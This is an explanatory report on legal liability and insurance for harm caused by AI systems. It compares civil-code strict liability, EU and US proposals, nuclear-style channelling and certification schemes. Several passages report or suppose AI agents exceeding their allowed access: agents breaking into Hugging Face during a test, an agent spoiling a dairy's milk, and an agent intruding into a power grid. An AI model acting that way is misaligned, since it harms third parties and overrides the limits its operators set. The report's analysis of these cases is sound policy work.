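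The risk from a tank is also much easier to price than the risk from an AI model. Most serious leaks come from corrosion, so an insurer can judge the risk from the tank's age and material, and from records of thousands of past leaks. No comparable record exists for catastrophic AI accidents, and a six-month-old model may already be out of date.

### When insurers act as regulators

Trout's December 2025 article tries to explain why insurance reduces harm in some industries and increases it in others. Insurance can improve safety only if companies would otherwise take too little care and insurers have both the means and a reason to correct this. Trout finds that AI developers meet the first condition, mainly because of competition, overconfidence and the limited reward for safety research that rivals can copy.

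Insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention. Insurers also have to study the risk of catastrophes in advance. An insurer can sell cheap cover for small claims and adjust the price as losses come in, but a single $2 billion claim could bankrupt it before it has a chance to adjust. In the pollution studies Trout reviews, insurance seems to reduce large accidents such as oil spills, but it sometimes makes the problem of frequent small releases worse.

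Trout also argues that strict liability makes insurers more useful in preventing harm. A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm or by helping its customer avoid blame for it. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about security failures hidden. Under fault liability, an insurer that dominated an industry might oppose better safety practices, because courts could start to expect them from all its customers. The rule on sources of increased danger removes much of this incentive, since proof of care is generally no defence. But the insurer could still gain from vague records that make it hard to prove what caused an accident.

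Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot for AI safety but probably will not unless governments require it. Trout thinks a broad requirement for many AI companies, with coverage limits of about $100 million and exclusions for catastrophes, would achieve little. A better rule, in Trout's view, would cover only a few leading developers and a short list of catastrophic risks, with limits of at least about $2 billion. It would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that cover only the business that owns them, because a developer paying premiums to its own captive would just be moving money within the group.

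Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell policies much above $500 million, so developers would probably have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Because a mutual would save on the claims of all its members, it could pay for research that no single developer would fund, such as the monitoring tool from the section on safety spending.

A mutual has drawbacks too. If the developers who own it are all overly optimistic about their models, they may set premiums too low or agree to lax safety rules. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial strength rating, but that would help only if the rating agency understood AI better than the developers did.

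The $2 billion limit would also change the financial incentives of small developers more than those of large ones. Suppose a developer with $2 billion of assets buys an accurately priced $2 billion policy. A $20 billion accident would put $4 billion at stake, half of it the developer's and half the insurer's, so the developer would spend $50 million on safety. Without the policy, it would spend nothing. A developer with $30 billion of assets would spend $150 million with or without the policy. For the largest companies, the benefit would have to come from inspections and shared research rather than the premium.

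The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell which AI developers are safer, given the difficulties insurers have had with cyber risk. Trout concedes that this is a serious challenge but answers that insurers could still base premiums on the size of a developer's business and the sectors it serves. Such premiums would discourage developers from releasing risky systems too widely, but they would not reward careful developers.

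### What AI insurance can a company buy in 2026?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that never mention AI, such as general liability and cyber insurance, which insurers call silent cover. An insurer that doesn't ask about a customer's agents cannot charge less for safe ones, so silent cover has the same effect as a flat premium. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but in another survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

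Insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own, and regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such forms.

A company can buy back some of the excluded cover. Some insurers add AI to an existing policy, often with a low limit, and a few sell separate AI policies for losses such as false answers, leaked data and copyright claims. In July 2026 the largest of these policies covered up to $50 million, one four-hundredth of the loss from the accident in our example.

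Larger policies would be expensive. Trout's conversations with insurers in 2025 suggested a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for typical cyber insurance. At 8 per cent, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. If the chance of a claim were 1 per cent, the insurer would expect to pay out only $3 million a year, so most of the price would be for uncertainty and the insurer's costs. The premium rewards safety only if it falls when the developer becomes safer, and a developer that halved its risk might save as little as $1.5 million a year.

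A frontier developer almost certainly cannot buy $20 billion of cover for a catastrophic AI accident in 2026. Trout estimates that $20 billion is about the most any company can insure commercially, even by combining several policies, and only established industries come near it. A developer's ordinary policies would probably also exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not pay out if its agent shut down a power grid.

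Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. Three companies supply the models for more than 80 per cent of business deployments, so one fault could cause losses for thousands of customers. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses that come from a failure of the underlying model. This would protect insurers, but it could leave possessors uninsured for harm they are liable for under the rule on sources of increased danger. The software company whose agent spoiled the dairy's milk, for example, might be liable as possessor for a fault in the developer's model that its policy did not cover. The company would then have to pay the dairy itself or try to recover the money from the developer.

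*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes an "AI insurance stack", a set of shared tools that would let insurers offer more cover. They include a common database of incidents, models of possible catastrophes and agreed definitions for contracts. The report points to Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Its mark became a common condition for insurance, and building codes later relied on its standards.

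The most important proposal for safety is to base premiums on tests of the AI system as well as on past claims. The report estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide to the risk from this year's agents. An insurer could instead measure how often an agent exceeds its access limits and reduce the premium when the rate falls. This would reward a developer before an accident, as the tank premiums did. But the tests must resemble real use, or developers will improve their scores without becoming much safer. Trout and two others who wrote the report also work for a company that sells a testing standard of this kind.

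Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They expect private insurers to handle catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions, and governments to pay most of the cost of anything larger. A government that charged every developer the same price for that protection would repeat the mistake of Michigan's tank fund.

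## How do current proposals for AI liability compare with the civil-code rule?

A Ukrainian or Russian court would have to extend an old rule to cover AI, while legislators in the European Union and the United States are debating rules written or rewritten with AI in mind. Most of these rules make the developer pay, whereas the civil codes make the possessor pay. But the rules that have advanced furthest through the legislative process require victims to prove that the product was defective or that reasonable care was lacking, which the civil codes don't require of someone harmed by a source of increased danger.

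### The European Union's product liability directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national rules under Directive 2024/2853, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products. The directive counts software as a product, so a company that develops an AI model and supplies it commercially can be a manufacturer.

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These presumptions should help people harmed by AI a good deal, though the company can still rebut them.

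A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence weakens the incentive to do safety research, because a developer that pays for a study and finds a new kind of danger may lose it. Under the rule on sources of increased danger, the developer would have to pay for the harm whether or not it had done the study.

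Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, lost data and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, so the dairy whose refrigeration an agent switched off would get nothing. If businesses suffered $14 billion of the harm in the $20 billion accident from the earlier examples, the developer would expect to pay at most $6 billion under the directive, and would spend $50 million a year on safety instead of $150 million. The directive does not cap compensation or require insurance. The 1985 directive it replaces let countries set a cap of at least €70 million.

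The directive also covers only products that have reached the market or entered service. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model, so a similar accident in Europe would probably fall outside the directive. The civil-code rule has no such gap because it applies to a company that possesses a dangerous thing, even if the company never sells it.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland will have both kinds of rule. The directive still allows claims on other grounds, so a dairy in one of these countries could still try to claim under the national clause on dangerous activities.

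### The dispute over the withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable like the makers of other products. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

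The 2022 text kept fault as the basis of most claims, so restoring it would not bring in strict liability. It made fault easier to prove, mainly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a duty of care, the court could presume that the breach had caused the AI's harmful output. Ukrainian and Russian victims already benefit from a presumption of fault, but they have no such help with causation.

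Kokalari's argument also has a weakness, because the AI Act provides for fines but gives victims no claim for compensation. Fines can make a company more careful, but only if a regulator notices the problem and acts. The liability act Van Sparrentak wants would also cover testing and development, which would close a gap in the product liability directive.

### The Trump administration's reliance on existing law

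Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build". Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks were defending existing law against new rules, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), although Bessent's statement sounds like an argument for strict liability.

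American law mostly requires negligence or a defect for liability, and the main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when an AI agent acts by itself. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable under present law. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Eastland, said it was unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

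The administration has not always wanted developers to bear more liability. An article in The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when someone else misuses their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. Developers' liability would be narrower than under the civil-code rule, which has no general exception for harm that a third person deliberately causes.

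### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act that would amend the hacking statute. According to the summary in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Either could face criminal as well as civil liability.

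This is a form of fault liability, and it may be weaker in one respect than the ordinary fault rule in Ukraine and Russia, where the defendant has to disprove fault. Its most distinctive feature is the criminal penalties. Murphy said executives could face prison, a risk that a company cannot move into a subsidiary or insure against. Criminal liability can therefore influence managers even when their company is too poor to pay damages. The proposal covers only hacking, and it does not address accidents that happen despite reasonable safeguards.

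Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to go further by adopting strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which comes closer to strict liability. It would make developers pay for harm that their agents cause even if the developers had taken reasonable care. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A third party such as the dairy could sue the developer without first arguing about whether the developer or the software company had possessed the agent.

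An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, applies product liability to AI. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports that a deployer can ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. A hospital that bought AI from a financially weak start-up would therefore be more likely to stay in the case than one that bought from a financially strong company, so it would have a reason to check the seller's finances before signing.

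### Bills in the states

Sponsors introduced New Jersey's chatbot bill, A5607, on 5 October 2026. An Assembly committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to the appropriations committee. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* explains that the bill expressly allows product liability claims against chatbot providers and adds rules on content and data privacy. If the bill became law, American courts would no longer have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

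The man who asked a chatbot about painkillers and alcohol would do better in New Jersey than under the civil codes, which would probably apply the fault rule to his claim. The dairy would do worse in New Jersey, because an agent harmed it and it never used a chatbot.

One of the Future of Life Institute's two model bills, set out in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would impose strict liability once an AI system causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Smaller accidents also count if together they reach one of these totals within twelve months. The bill covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. It exempts universities, deployers and users.

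If several frontier developers contributed to a model, the victim could claim full compensation from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to each one's contribution to the harm. Contracts that make customers reimburse the developer, like the indemnity in the dairy example, would be void.

The spoiled milk is far below the threshold, so existing law would still apply to the dairy. The bill would cover the $20 billion accident. A developer that could pay for that accident would have a reason to spend $150 million on safety, but one with $6 billion would still spend only $50 million, because the institute's summary includes no duty to hold insurance or other funds. The threshold also creates an odd incentive to keep damage just below it. A developer that limits a disaster's property damage to $900 million may face ordinary negligence rules instead of strict liability,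 so preventing the last $100 million of damage could spare it from paying for any of the damage.

The institute's other model bill is closer to the European directive. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably, and it gives courts factors for deciding when a model is defective.

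Illinois has considered a bill, SB 3444, that uses almost the same figures, but to shield frontier developers from liability. The shield would apply if their AI killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did over $1 billion of damage to property. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would remove the financial reason for the developer in our example to prevent the $20 billion accident, but the developer would still have a financial reason to prevent smaller ones.

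Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has moved towards supporting more liability. Stanciuc cites a Politico report that Altman had floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A framework limited to that ability would not cover some other serious risks, such as a chatbot that helps someone design a pathogen. It would also depend on tests of which models have that ability, and developers run many of those tests themselves.

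### Strict liability through the courts

American courts could apply strict liability to advanced AI without a new statute, because they already apply it to abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI meets the main condition, which is that a serious risk remains after every reasonable precaution. As evidence, he cites AI developers' own statements that models are getting better at breaking into computers and that no safeguard is perfect. This reasoning is very close to the Soviet test of incomplete control.

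Porcaro concedes that the claim would not be easy to win. American courts have traditionally applied the rule to injuries and property damage, while much of the harm from AI is stolen data and lost money. Ukrainian claimants face a similar difficulty. One version of the American test also excludes activities in common usage, and a court may think that running AI agents is becoming common. Porcaro suggests that state legislatures could declare the activity ultrahazardous.

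Under Porcaro's rule, the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it might be jointly liable. This would settle the hardest case under the civil codes, where a business uses a model running on the developer's computers, because the dairy could claim from both the business and the developer. The rule would not cover the developer of an open-weight model. If the software company ran such a model on its own machines, it would be both host and user. If it rented the machines, the cloud company would share the liability, although it had neither trained the model nor chosen its task.

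Weil also regards the training and use of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, but would concentrate liability on developers. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil was more concerned with harm to third parties than with how AI companies treat their customers, who can at least compare products and negotiate terms. Weil would require insurance that increases with the danger of the system, in addition to the extra damages for near misses described earlier.

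### The nuclear model

Nuclear law goes furthest in making sure that victims get paid. Ukraine and Russia both belong to the Vienna Convention of 1963, which makes only the operator of a nuclear plant liable, even if the operator was not at fault. Lawyers call this concentration of liability on one party channelling. A victim cannot sue the reactor's designer or the company that sold a faulty valve. The operator can recover money from a supplier only if their written contract allows it, and from an individual only if that person meant to cause the damage.

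With channelling, victims know whom to sue. One insurance policy can also cover an accident, so dozens of suppliers do not each have to insure against the same loss. Suppliers wanted it too, because American manufacturers in the 1950s were reluctant to build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them.

The convention lets countries cap the operator's liability and requires the operator to hold insurance or another guarantee up to the cap. Ukraine's 2001 statute sets the cap at 150 million of the International Monetary Fund's special drawing rights, roughly $200 million. Another accident like Chernobyl would cost many times that, so most of the loss would fall on the state or the victims. Still, Ukrainian law already treats one source of increased danger separately from the general rule, by specifying who is liable and requiring secured funds for compensation, and parliament could do the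 same for AI.

The American system raises much more money. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all US reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total around $16 billion. The shared layer gives every owner a financial reason to worry about badly run plants elsewhere. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants, although fear of stricter regulation was probably a stronger motive than the shared payments.

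Trout proposed a version of this system for AI in 2024. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a ceiling, for harm from what Trout calls critical AI occurrences. These are events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Developers would have to insure against this liability.

Nuclear law makes the operator of a reactor liable, and the operator is seldom the company that designed it. In AI, the closest equivalent of the operator is a business that runs a model, and the closest equivalent of the designer is the developer. Trout borrows the idea of a single defendant but picks the developer instead of the operator. This change makes sense because a developer can correct a design much more cheaply than a thousand customers can work around it.

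A ceiling on liability doesn't necessarily reduce safety spending. In our example, a developer that could pay $12 billion, or that bought accurately priced insurance, would still spend $150 million a year on safety under a $12 billion ceiling, but would spend only $50 million under a $5 billion ceiling. But legislators would have to set the ceiling without knowing what safety measures cost or how well they work, and strict liability is meant to spare courts from having to determine this.

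The shared layer would also be harder to fund for AI. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion without ruining any one owner, but five AI developers would have to find $3 billion each, possibly just after one of them had gone bankrupt. Investors might also lose confidence in the whole industry at the same time.

Exclusive liability also has a drawback, because customers would pay nothing towards a catastrophe that their own carelessness had made possible. The software company that gave its agent wide permissions would have less reason to restrict them. Trout reduces this problem by limiting exclusive liability to critical occurrences. The company would remain liable for ordinary accidents, and the restrictions that prevent those often prevent catastrophes too. The developer could also require these restrictions in its contract with the company.

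### Certification in return for protection

In 2025 the policy researcher Dean Ball proposed that private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, should certify frontier developers that volunteer. A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Earlier, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball had discussed a looser arrangement in which companies or a standards body would set best practices, and a company that followed them would be safe from liability. A reader replied that carmakers already have standards of this kind for software.

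The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls immunity in return for safeguards the "carrot" and ordinary liability the "stick". The more liability a developer expects, the more it would be willing to spend on safeguards to gain immunity. Suppose customers' misuse accounts for all the harm in our example. A developer that expected to pay for all of it would face costs of at least $350 million a year, so it would accept a certificate that required almost that much safety spending. If courts made it pay for only a tenth of the harm, its cheapest choice would be to spend nothing on safety and expect to pay $80 million, so it would refuse any certificate that cost more than that.

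A strict background rule would therefore make Ball's scheme more attractive to developers. Once a developer joined, the certifier's standard would determine how much it spent. If the standard required only $50 million, the developer would spend less than under strict liability alone. Certifiers that compete for customers might gradually lower their standards, so government supervision of them is very important. A good certifier has an advantage over a court, though, because it can respond to a worrying test result before anyone is hurt.

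California took a step towards having the necessary auditors in September 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to Internazionale's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

### Would strict liability hurt open models?

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reported in October on objections that strict liability could curb open-source AI and that it could push developers into their customers' markets.

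Strict liability can stop a useful service, as in the medical chatbot example. The problem is worse for open models, because their developers usually earn little from the people who download them. If a model were worth $500 million a year to its users, a strictly liable developer would refuse to publish it whether the expected harm was $50 million or $800 million a year, although refusing would be right only in the second case, where the harm exceeds the benefit.

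Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that open models make it harder to divide responsibility. The model's maker, a cloud provider, the firm that customised an agent and the user who gave it a task may all be involved.

Legislators can soften the rule for open models. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The Future of Life Institute would make the developer liable for only five years after release, and only for catastrophes that were reasonably foreseeable. The limit on model size would also exempt most small open models. But a foreseeability test brings back some of the argument about what the developer should have known, and a dangerous model can still cause harm after five years, although defences against it may have improved.

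Public money could also support releases that are worth more than they cost, as Weil proposes for other useful AI. This would at least be easier for an agency than subsidizing individual chatbot answers, because companies publish only a limited number of large open models.

### Would developers compete with their customers?

The other objection is that liability could push developers to replace the businesses that build products on their models. Suppose an accounting firm pays a developer $10 million a year to use the developer's agents, and the firm's careless settings cause $12 million of expected harm a year. If the developer has to pay for that harm, it loses $2 million a year on this customer. It could raise the fee, demand better settings, or drop the firm and sell its own accounting service, where it would control the settings and keep the profit. If many developers chose the last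 option, a few AI companies might end up running a large part of the economy.

A developer can usually manage its liability more cheaply by contract than by entering the customer's market. It can limit what agents may do, charge careless customers more, or try to recover part of the damages from them. Buying insurance for a customer is also easier than learning the customer's trade. Developers already have a strong reason to enter profitable markets, so liability would often speed up a decision they might have made anyway.

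The reply is weaker if the law prevents developers from using contracts in this way. The Future of Life Institute's bill voids indemnities and exempts deployers, so a developer would have fewer ways to make a customer careful. However, the bill applies only to catastrophes, which an accounting firm is unlikely to cause, though a power company's contractor might. In Shavell's model, a merger between the developer and the customer would also solve the problem of divided incentives, so it could make an activity safer while making the market less competitive.

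The civil-code rule gives developers the opposite incentive, because a developer is much less likely to be the possessor if its customers download the model. A developer worried about Article 1187 or Article 1079 would therefore have reason to publish its weights and stay uninvolved in how customers use the model. This would benefit open models, but the developer would escape liability by giving up the ability to correct or withdraw a dangerous system.

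### The proposals side by side

The entries for the three American bills are based on press reports and summaries, and the bills' texts may still change. The last column assumes that a court would apply the civil-code rule to the AI system in question.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers liability | Who pays | Main defences or limits | Ceiling | Required insurance | Likely effect on developers' safety spending |
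|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian and Russian codes | Harm from a source of increased danger | The possessor | Force majeure, the victim's intent, unlawful seizure | No general one | For cars and dangerous facilities, not for AI as such | Large if the developer runs the model, small if customers download it |
| EU product liability directive | A defect that harms an individual | The manufacturer, including a software developer | A defect nobody could have discovered; no claims by businesses | None | None | Moderate; little reward for research into unknown dangers |
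| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking without reasonable safeguards, or reckless use | The developer, the operator or both | Reasonable safeguards | None mentioned | None mentioned | Up to the standard that courts set |
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm by a developer's agent | The developer | Reasonable care is no defence | None mentioned | None mentioned | Large for developers that can pay |
| New Jersey chatbot bill | A defective chatbot | The chatbot provider | Those of product liability law | None mentioned | None mentioned | Some for chatbots, little for agents |
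| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill | Catastrophic harm from a frontier model | Every frontier developer in the chain | Harm below the threshold; for open models, a five-year limit | None | None | Large for developers that can pay |
| Porcaro | Harm from testing or using advanced AI | The host and the user | Possibly harm that is not physical | None | None | Large if the developer is the host |
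| Weil | Harm from advanced AI, with extra damages for near misses | The developer | Care is no defence | None | Yes, according to the danger | Very large, if courts can estimate small risks |
| Trout | A catastrophe or an event that could easily have been one | The developer alone | Ordinary accidents stay under existing law | Yes | Yes | Large if the ceiling is high and premiums reflect risk |
| Ball | Existing law, with protection for certified developers | Whoever existing law makes liable | Certification protects against suits over customers' misuse | None | None | Up to the certifier's standard |

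The civil-code rule is in some respects the broadest in the table. It sets no minimum amount of harm, protects businesses as well as consumers, and covers tests of unreleased models. Victims do not have to find a defect in a system they cannot inspect. But the rule lacks three features found elsewhere in the table.

### A named developer

The codes don't mention developers, so a victim can hold one liable only by showing that it possessed the system. The CLAIM Act draft, the catastrophe bill and Trout's scheme avoid that argument by naming the developer as the liable party in advance. This saves legal costs and lets a developer plan its safety work knowing that it will have to pay. Under the codes, a developer with a fair chance of persuading a judge that its customer was the possessor will give less weight to the risk of liability.

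Suppose a developer thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of being held the possessor. It would then expect to pay $8 billion of a $20 billion accident and would spend $50 million on safety, the same as if a court had divided the liability between the two companies. A short statute could remove this uncertainty by naming developers, as the CIS model law does for high-risk AI.

### Secured funds

Neither code ensures that the possessor of an AI system can pay damages. Ukraine and Russia have solved this problem for cars, dangerous facilities and nuclear plants by making insurance compulsory, so they would need a statute that extends this duty to AI. But insurers could not yet cover the largest possible accidents (see the previous section).

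A compensation fund is another way to secure the money, and ARI discusses no-fault compensation as a "net" beneath the other two approaches. The United States pays people injured by common vaccines from a fund that collects 75 cents in tax for each disease a dose protects against. Victims do not have to prove fault or a defect. But a flat tax does not reward manufacturers for making safer vaccines, just as Michigan's fund did not reward petrol stations for replacing old tanks. To reward safety, an AI fund would need to charge developers less when their test results improved.

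### A response to near misses

Compensation under the codes depends on harm, so a near miss costs the possessor very little. Suppose an AI agent enters a power grid's control system and leaves without switching anything off, and the grid company spends $2 million checking its computers. Under the codes, the company could claim that sum and probably nothing more. A court using Weil's method would add $500 million if it found that the intrusion had carried a one-in-twenty chance of a $10 billion blackout.

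The codes provide some remedies for danger that has not yet caused harm. Article 1065 of the Russian code lets a court prohibit an activity that threatens future harm, and Article 1163 of the Ukrainian code lets a threatened person demand that whoever created the threat remove it. A grid company could ask a court under these articles to stop the operator from running the agent. That might prevent a second intrusion, but it would cost the developer less than $500 million and would have little influence on other developers.

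The grid company would also have to find out about the intrusion. Neither article requires a developer to tell anyone that its agent has been inside their systems. In the United States, the White House's AI task force told companies in October 2026 to disclose such incidents immediately. Eastland reports that the task force threatened consequences for late disclosure but did not specify them.
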